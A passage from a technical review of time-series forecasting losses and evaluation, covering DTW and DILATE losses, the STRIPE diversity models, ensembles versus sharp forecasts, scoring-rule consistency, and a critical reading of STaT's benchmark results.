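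Computing the energy score on short stretches of the path can also help. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) simulated forecasts that differed only in their dependence and found that energy scores on short stretches separated them better than the energy score on the whole path. Ziel and Berk propose a score for the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes only the dependence, and multiply it by the average CRPS. The combined score distinguished strongly between right and wrong dependence.

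None of these scores expresses timing error in hours. *Evaluating the quality of scenarios of short-term wind power generation* (Pinson and Girard) adds event-based checks that are better suited to this. An evaluator picks an event, takes the share of trajectories in which it happens as its forecast probability, and compares that with how often it really happens. The evaluator can treat peak time similarly, by taking the highest step of each trajectory and computing the CRPS of the resulting distribution. In the example, the three trajectories score 0.44 steps, the sharp middle peak alone 0.67 and the late ensemble 0.78. The hump also scores 0.67, so this check, like the peak-hour error, needs a separate score for height.

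### Generating trajectories step by step or all at once

A recursive model can generate sharp trajectories if it draws each value at random instead of forecasting the average. In the example, the value at step 2 is 1 with a probability of one third, in which case the peak is early. If the model draws a 0, the value at step 3 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that draw determines when the peak occurs. Because each value depends on the earlier ones, each trajectory has exactly one peak. A recursive model that forecasts the mean would instead feed back 0.5 at step 3, a value that never occurs there.

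DeepAR, a recurrent network and a standard benchmark, draws values in this way from a predicted normal distribution. According to Wang and colleagues, recursive models accumulate errors over long horizons and are slow to run, and newer models such as Timer-XL shorten the chain by generating a patch of several steps at a time. Drawing at random matters here too, because the usual training loss for these models is a squared error at each step given the true earlier values, and a network trained on it learns only the average of the next step or patch.

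Diffusion models generate the whole path at once. In training, the program adds noise to real futures until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process given the past. To forecast, the model starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time. Each removal uses the partly cleaned values at all time steps, so the model can capture how they depend on each other. However, producing one path takes many passes through the network.

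### STRIPE

Even when many forecasts are sampled, most may show the same timing. In *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Structured Shape and Temporal Diversity*, Le Guen and Thome (2020) trained a network called STRIPE to produce ten trajectories that differ in shape and timing.

STRIPE begins with an ordinary forecasting network trained on the DILATE loss. One part of the network summarises the past, and another turns the summary into a forecast. STRIPE adds two short lists of numbers to the summary, one meant to control the forecast's shape and the other its timing. Two more networks propose different values for these lists.

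A diversity loss trains the proposals. It starts from a table of how similar each pair of trajectories is, and rewards sets with little similarity:

$$L_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_{n}\frac{\lambda_n}{1+\lambda_n},$$

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table. Three identical trajectories give −0.75 and three completely dissimilar ones −1.5. For shape, two trajectories are similar if their soft-DTW is low. For timing, they are similar if their soft-DTW is low and the warping path between them also stays near the diagonal.

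When forecasting, STRIPE generates ten shapes and then ten timings for each shape. Shape comes first because a difference in timing is only meaningful between trajectories of similar shape. Le Guen and Thome drew ten of the resulting 100 trajectories at random for their tests.

Their main test used artificial data in which each input had ten possible futures, differing in the height and position of a sudden step. In the table, quality is the average DILATE error between each forecast and the nearest real future. Diversity is the average error between each real future and the nearest forecast, so a model that misses some of the possible timings scores badly. Lower is better throughout. The basic sampler is a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers and past values into a forecast.

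| Model | Quality | Diversity | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sampler, trained on MSE | 48.8 | 85.4 | 76.4 |
| Basic sampler, trained on DILATE | 28.3 | 67.8 | 62.2 |
| STRIPE, built on the DILATE sampler | 30.7 | 35.5 | 60.5 |
| DeepAR | 67.0 | 45.4 | 62.4 |

STRIPE nearly halved the diversity error of the sampler it was built on. Its quality was slightly worse, but Le Guen and Thome consider the two results statistically equivalent. Timing error improved the most, falling from 48.6 to 13.2 on the Temporal Distortion Index. The improvement in CRPS came almost entirely from replacing MSE with DILATE, though CRPS doesn't measure whether each trajectory is plausible as a whole.

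Using separate measures for quality and diversity was essential. When Le Guen and Thome used DILATE for both, the timing error fell only to 42.8, because the diversity loss pushed the trajectories' DILATE error up while the quality loss pushed it down.

### STRIPE on real data

Real series have only one future per input, so Le Guen and Thome reported the average error of the ten trajectories and the error of the best one. The table compares 24-hour forecasts from STRIPE, DeepAR and N-Beats, which makes a single forecast and was trained on MSE.

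| Measure | STRIPE | DeepAR | N-Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, MSE of the best trajectory | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Traffic, average MSE | 10.1 | 15.1 | 7.8 |
| Traffic, CRPS | 29.8 | 24.6 | 37.1 |
| Electricity, MSE of the best trajectory | 23.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Electricity, average MSE | 29.7 | 67.6 | 24.6 |
| Electricity, CRPS | 34.8 | 34.5 | 36.3 |

Scoring only the best of ten trajectories is generous, since a user can't know in advance which one will be best, and a wide scatter raises the chance that one is close to the actual series. On average, STRIPE's trajectories had a higher MSE than N-Beats' single forecast. Sharp forecasts are expected to have a higher MSE, and STRIPE's increase was much smaller than DeepAR's.

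DeepAR had a clearly better CRPS than STRIPE on Traffic. A likely reason is that STRIPE's diversity loss rewards differences between trajectories regardless of how often each timing occurs. If the peak comes at six on nine days out of ten and at eight on the other, the loss favours covering both times over matching their frequencies. Users should therefore check the share of STRIPE's trajectories with a given timing against past outcomes before treating it as a probability.

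A later version, STRIPE++, addresses part of this. According to *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria*, it learns the shape and timing numbers from the real future during training, and its diversity loss gives less weight to trajectories with a high DILATE error. On the artificial data, STRIPE++ lowered the CRPS from 60.5 to 48.6 with about the same diversity. On Traffic and Electricity, its best and average errors were almost the same as STRIPE's.

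### One sharp forecast or an ensemble

Weather forecasting has moved quickly towards sampling. Subich and colleagues describe ensembles as the conventional remedy for over-smooth forecasts. GenCast, for example, generates random weather forecasts by diffusion, and AIFS-CRPS trains a network to produce random forecasts that score well on the CRPS. The second term of the CRPS rewards spread, so a network that always issued the average would score badly. But when the CRPS is computed separately at each point, independent noise can score as well as realistic weather, as the table of scores for the eight-step example shows.

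Subich and colleagues argue that making a good ensemble and making a sharp forecast are different problems. A physics-based weather model produces a plausible, detailed atmosphere in every run, and forecasters turn it into an ensemble by starting it from slightly different conditions. An ensemble can also have the right spread without any sharp members. The paper cites a large ensemble built from 29 separately trained networks that was well calibrated, meaning its probabilities matched how often events happened, although each network's forecasts were too smooth.

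A single sharp forecast is also useful on its own. Subich and colleagues note that over-smooth fields are less suitable for tasks that use a forecast as input, such as steering a conventional weather model or combining forecasts with new observations. A sharp forecast also gives a better estimate of an event's severity, and their adjusted loss improved forecasts of tropical cyclone strength.

But a single sharp forecast doesn't show how uncertain its timing is. In the eight-step example, a sharp peak at step 4 is exactly right one time in three, and nothing in the forecast shows that the peak could come at step 3 or 5 instead. A battery owner who trusts it discharges at step 4 and usually misses the peak. The hump at least shows that the load could rise at any of steps 3 to 5, although it gives the wrong height. With the three trajectories, the owner knows to keep 3 units ready from step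 3 to step 5 and to discharge when the load starts to climb to 4.

The adjusted loss can't remove this risk, because it restores an event's height but gives no estimate of how far off its timing may be.

Sharp forecasts can make better ensembles, though. Subich and colleagues found that groups of staggered GraphCast forecasts had more spread relative to their error after fine-tuning on the adjusted loss. This was an improvement because groups of forecasts from deterministic neural weather models usually have too little spread. The researchers hope to use the loss to build an ensemble in which every member is realistic.

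Anyone with a single-forecast model can build a similar group with little extra computation by reusing earlier forecasts. A utility that updates its load forecast every six hours already has several forecasts of tomorrow evening. If they put the peak at six, seven and nine o'clock, the timing is uncertain. Subich and colleagues caution that the forecasts in such a group aren't interchangeable, since the older ones are less accurate. The forecasts also come from the same model, so if it always predicts the peak an hour late, they will agree on the wrong time.

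## Choosing a loss, tuning it and checking the gain

Switching to a new loss or an ensemble takes more work than training on MSE, and neither helps if the inputs contain no information about when an event will happen. A modeller should therefore train a network on MSE first, then find out what kind of error it makes and how much that error matters to the user.

### Diagnosing the MSE baseline

At each lead time, the baseline has to beat a forecast that repeats the last value, and also a seasonal forecast if the series has a daily or weekly pattern. If it doesn't, and its predicted changes are unrelated to the real ones, better inputs will help more than a different loss.

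The amplitude rule also helps tell whether a forecast is flat because of the MSE loss or because of poor training. If the forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and varies 0.6 times as much, its flatness is what successful MSE training produces, and only a different loss or an ensemble will bring back the peaks. If it varies only 0.4 times as much, it is flatter than its skill justifies, and the likely cause is poor training. Multiplying that forecast by 1.5 would lower its MSE from 0.68 to 0.64 of the outcome's variance.

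The next step is to separate timing errors from size errors, for example by plotting the remaining error against the offset allowed between matched steps. An error that disappears when the forecast is allowed to shift by a step or two is a timing error. A low, wide hump looks like a size error on this plot even when uncertain timing caused it, so the amplitude check should come first.

### Putting a price on each error

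A forecast can be good for one user and useless for another. For the earlier outcome (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0), suppose a utility empties a battery holding 3 units in the step with the highest forecast load, and a flood office issues a warning whenever the forecast reaches 3.

| Forecast | MSE | Highest load left after using the battery | Flood warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, half height | 0.56 | 1 | None |
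| Flat | 2.25 | 4 | None |
| One step late | 2.5 | 4 | Yes, for one step too late |

MSE ranks the half-height forecast first, which suits the battery owner. For the flood office, that forecast is as useless as the flat one. Only the late forecast leads to a warning, and it has the worst MSE.

It helps to ask the forecast's user how bad a timing error is compared with an error in size. The modeller can use an answer such as "a peak one step late is as bad as a peak of 3 instead of 4" to set the weights in the loss.

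### The forecast that each score favours

Gneiting calls a score consistent for a summary of the forecaster's probability distribution, such as its mean or median, if reporting that summary gives the lowest expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

Using a score that doesn't match the reported summary, such as the mean or median, can rank the worse forecaster first. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value that was small on most days and occasionally very large. One forecaster knew the process and reported the true mean for each day. Another always forecast 0.05, a twentieth of the long-run average. The informed forecaster had a lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). When the informed forecaster used the same knowledge to report the median instead, the absolute error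 fell to 0.86.

The forecast with the lowest expected DTW is stranger. Suppose the forecaster knows that the peak will come at step 3, 4 or 5, with equal probability.

| Forecast | Expected MSE | Expected DTW cost | Average error in peak time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged hump | 1.03 | 5.11 | 0.67 steps |
| Sharp peak at step 4 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.67 steps |
| Sharp peak at step 6 | 3.75 | 0 | 2 steps |
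| Flat | 2.25 | 18 | undefined |

A forecast with its peak at step 6 is certain to be wrong, yet its DTW cost is zero whichever outcome occurs. The expected DTW cost is lowest for the series that lies closest to all the possible futures after warping. Cuturi and Blondel compute such a series when they average groups of recordings. In this example, a forecast with a sharp peak at any step from 3 to 6 has the lowest expected cost.

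Replacing the hump with a sharp peak at step 4 removes the whole DTW cost without any new information about the peak. A lower DTW cost reported in a paper is therefore evidence of sharper forecasts, but it is evidence of better foresight only if a timing score improves too.

The comparison is also unfair if a paper trains its own model on a shape loss, trains the competing models on MSE and ranks them all by DTW. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which score will be used and, where several scores favour different summaries, letting them submit a separate forecast for each. For neural networks, this means training every network on every loss in the comparison.

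Scores for the time of an event differ in the same way. Suppose the daily peak comes at 6 pm with a probability of 40%, at 7 pm with 25% and at 10 pm with 35%. The best forecast is 6 pm if the score counts exact hits, and the median, 7 pm, if it is the absolute error. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses the median event time to rank forecasters. Under the squared error, the best whole-hour forecast is 8 pm, although the peak never comes then. The timing term in DILATE also squares the offset, so it tends to have the same effect.

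### Choosing the loss

If the user pays for errors period by period, as an energy trader does, MSE or MAE is the right loss. If the user needs to know how severe an event will be and can accept a small delay, DILATE is the most direct choice for single events, although a retest by another team found it worse than MSE on nearly every measure. The adjusted spectral loss is better tested on weather maps, where each scale contains many waves, than on a short load curve. If the exact hour matters most, a second network output that gives a probability for each hour, as in PeakFocus, is more useful than any loss on the load curve alone. A user who can prepare for several timings should get an ensemble.

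In the table, the cost is the growth in training computation with the horizon k.

| Loss | Light or no penalty for | Heavy penalty for | Cost | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Flattening an event with uncertain timing | A sharp event at the wrong time | k | None |
| MAE | Leaving out an event unlikely at any one step | A sharp event at the wrong time | k | None |
| Soft-DTW | Delays, unless the window cuts the event | Missing events, wrong height | k² | γ |
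| DILATE | Short delays | Missing events, wrong height, long delays | k² | γ and α |
| Adjusted spectral loss | Noise in phase between fast and slow waves | Flattening, and delays as much as MSE | k log k | Frequency bands |
| Absolute Fourier loss | Flattening a late event | Delays | k log k | Weight against MSE |
| TILDE-Q | Constant error in level, in one term | Delays | k log k | Three weights |
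| Slope penalty | Constant error in level | Delays, more than MSE | k | Weight β |
| PeakFocus loss | False alarms outside the peak window | Peaks two or more steps off | k | Three weights, window |
| Patch loss | Shifts within a patch, in the mean term only | Most other shifts | k | Patch length, weights |

Wang and colleagues list soft-DTW, DILATE, the absolute Fourier loss and the patch loss as suitable for any backbone, with no extra computation when the network makes a forecast. The extra computation comes during training, and Kudrat and colleagues consider it heavy enough to limit the use of DTW-based losses on large problems. Filling one table of 96 by 96 cells takes little computation, but a training step can require many tables. With 862 road sensors, a batch of 32 and a separate path for each sensor, one step fills 27,584 tables, or about 254 million cells.

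### Tuning on validation data

Some evidence supports starting from weights trained on MSE. In Cuturi and Blondel's test with γ = 0.01, soft-DTW's lead over the pointwise loss in average DTW rank was about three times as wide from a warm start as from a random one. The ranks compare networks only within each kind of start, so they don't show that a warm start lowers the DTW cost. Subich and colleagues also started from a trained network when they fine-tuned GraphCast. Le Guen and Thome describe no warm start for DILATE, so using one there is a reasonable but untested guess.

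For series rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, γ = 0.01 is a sensible first value. If training then produces invalid numbers, the cause may be an overflow in older GPU code, which Shapira Weber and Freifeld fixed. Their speed tests used γ = 1, so they measure how fast the loss runs but not how well training works at small γ.

The user's exchange rate gives a starting value for α. The modeller takes real outcomes from the validation data and makes two damaged copies of each, one delayed by a step and one with the height error that the user considers equally bad. With S for the shape term and T for the timing term, DILATE gives both copies the same loss when

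$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}=\frac{T_{\text{late}}-T_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{low}}-S_{\text{late}}}.$$

In the eight-step example, a one-step delay counts as much as forecasting a peak of 3 instead of 4 when α is only about 0.08, which may leave the shape term too weak. Dividing the series by 4, so that the peak is 1, raises this α to about 0.6. The calculation should therefore use the same scaling as the training data.

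The modeller can then train with a few values of α on either side of the starting value and plot the timing error against the MSE. Le Guen and Thome chose α by the DTW cost alone, which put no limit on the MSE. A safer rule is to set the largest rise in MSE that the user would accept and choose the α with the lowest timing error within that limit.

### Checking the gain

A network trained on a score usually improves on that score, so the final test needs scores that are not in the loss. For Le Guen and Thome's recurrent network, training with DILATE instead of MSE improved the TDI, which is part of the DILATE loss, by 6% to 20%, but improved the Hausdorff distance, which is not part of it, by only 1% to 6%.

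Random variation between training runs can be larger than the gain. On Traffic, the recurrent network's TDI was 15.4 with a standard deviation of 2.25 after MSE training, and 14.4 with a standard deviation of 1.58 after DILATE. To detect a true difference δ in about 80% of experiments, a common rule of thumb asks for

$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each loss, where s is the standard deviation between runs. Here s is about 1.9 and δ is 1.0, so the comparison would need about 60 runs. Le Guen and Thome did ten, which is more than many papers do, and rightly counted this result as a tie.

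Scores with the same name are often defined differently. Le Guen and Thome report a TDI of 15.4 for hourly road traffic, labelled as multiplied by 10, while another paper on road traffic reports 0.011. The horizons and scaling both differ, so the two numbers can't be compared. For DTW, *BITS* (2026), a benchmark for irregularly sampled series, sums unsquared differences between matched values, while most of the losses above use squared ones.

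Even within one paper, equal TDI values at different horizons mean different delays. With the squared-sum version, the typical offset along the path is at most $\sqrt{k\cdot\text{TDI}}$ for a horizon of $k$ steps. With a TDI of 0.073 on hourly data, the typical offset can be up to 2.6 hours at a horizon of 96 steps and up to 7.2 hours at 720. Averaging the TDI over several horizons hides this difference.

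Fixed test windows can cut events in two, which can give a late forecast a higher DTW cost than a flat one. Leaving out floods that crest after the window ends keeps only the early ones, which would make a model that always forecasts too early look better than it is. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* covers this kind of cut-off.

One remedy is to replace any forecast or actual time beyond the window with the end of the window, and then use the absolute error. The median is still the best forecast, because capping the median gives the median of the capped times, which is not generally true of the mean.

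Many benchmarks, including most tests of the frequency and patch losses, report only MSE and MAE. A lower MSE can come from better smoothing alone. Subich and colleagues note that GraphCast's developers ran extensive extra checks under an "optimal blurring" model to show that GraphCast's lead over conventional forecasts was not an artefact of smoothing. For a single series, a modeller can run a similar check by fitting one scale factor per lead time to each model on validation data, then comparing the rescaled forecasts.

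*BITS* goes further than most benchmarks by reporting DTW, the difference in the number of change points, and the ratio of information entropy (a measure of complexity) between the forecast and the outcome. The last two can reveal a flattened forecast, but neither measures delay. A late copy of the eight-step outcome has the same number of change points and the same values in a different order, so it scores perfectly on both.

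### STaT's reported gains

*STaT* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports MSE, MAE, DTW and TDI together, which makes its results easier to check than most. Its network combines the numbers in a series with a text description and a string of letters, each standing for a straight segment of a certain length and rise. The training loss is MSE plus four terms that compare the main trend and the mean, spread and correlation of short patches. None of these terms uses a warping path, so DTW and TDI are independent checks on the forecasts.

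Cheng and colleagues report that STaT reduces the usual error measures by up to 8.9% and shape distortion by up to 8.5%. The next table compares its errors, averaged over horizons of 96 to 720 steps, with those of the best of nine competing models on each measure. The best competing model often differs between columns.

| Dataset | MSE: STaT / best rival | DTW: STaT / best rival | TDI: STaT / best rival |
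|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.401 / 0.405 | 6.797 / 6.975 | 0.065 / 0.070 |
| ETTh2 | 0.327 / 0.330 | 6.303 / 6.146 | 0.121 / 0.130 |
| ETTm1 | 0.344 / 0.329 | 5.807 / 5.813 | 0.084 / 0.089 |
| ETTm2 | 0.247 / 0.248 | 4.978 / 4.935 | 0.118 / 0.118 |
| Electricity | 0.160 / 0.159 | 4.316 / 4.450 | 0.015 / 0.015 |
| Traffic | 0.396 / 0.388 | 6.742 / 6.364 | 0.011 / 0.012 |
| Weather | 0.223 / 0.224 | 4.598 / 4.708 | 0.153 / 0.145 |
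| Exchange | 0.357 / 0.392 | 6.389 / 6.979 | 0.191 / 0.167 |

Both headline figures come from Exchange, a set of daily exchange rates. On the other seven datasets, STaT's MSE is at most 1% below the best rival's and its DTW at most 3% below. Across all eight, the median gain is 0.4% for MSE and 1.2% for DTW. The comparison has no persistence forecast, the obvious benchmark for exchange rates. The DTW gain on Exchange also depends on the amount of training data. With 10% of the training data, DLinear, a simple linear model, had a lower DTW than STaT (6.650 against 7.049).

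The TDI results look better, with four outright wins and two ties. However, the 8.3% gain that Cheng and colleagues report on Traffic is the difference between 0.011 and 0.012, one unit in the last printed digit, so the gain before rounding could be anywhere from 0% to 16%. The tables don't include the spread between runs, and the other TDI gains, of 6% to 7%, are about the size that Le Guen and Thome could not distinguish from chance with ten runs of a much smaller network. FEDformer, an older transformer, has the lowest TDI on Weather and Exchange but the highest MSE and DTW on both, which is a good reason not to read the TDI alone.

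STaT's DTW values are probably square roots, although the printed formula has no root. On ETTh1, they rise from 3.67 at 96 steps to 10.91 at 720, a factor of 3.0. The total squared error over the horizon rises by a factor of about 9.3, whose square root is also about 3.0. If the values are square roots, the 8.5% gain on Exchange corresponds to a gain of about 16% in the squared cost that other papers report.

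It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the network. Trained on MSE alone, STaT has a DTW of 7.413 on ETTh1. Cheng and colleagues note that this is still better than the 7.416 of Time-VLM, which turns series into images, but the difference is only 0.04%, and four other models have a lower DTW than either. STaT has the lowest DTW on this dataset only when trained with its own loss, and the other models were not trained with that loss.

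The input length raises a similar doubt. Cheng and colleagues give it as 96 steps, but they report that 512 worked best on most datasets, and they took some of the competing models' results from an earlier paper. A cleaner test would retrain GPT4TS, the strongest competing model by DTW on ETTh1, with the same loss and inputs, over enough runs to show how much the results vary.
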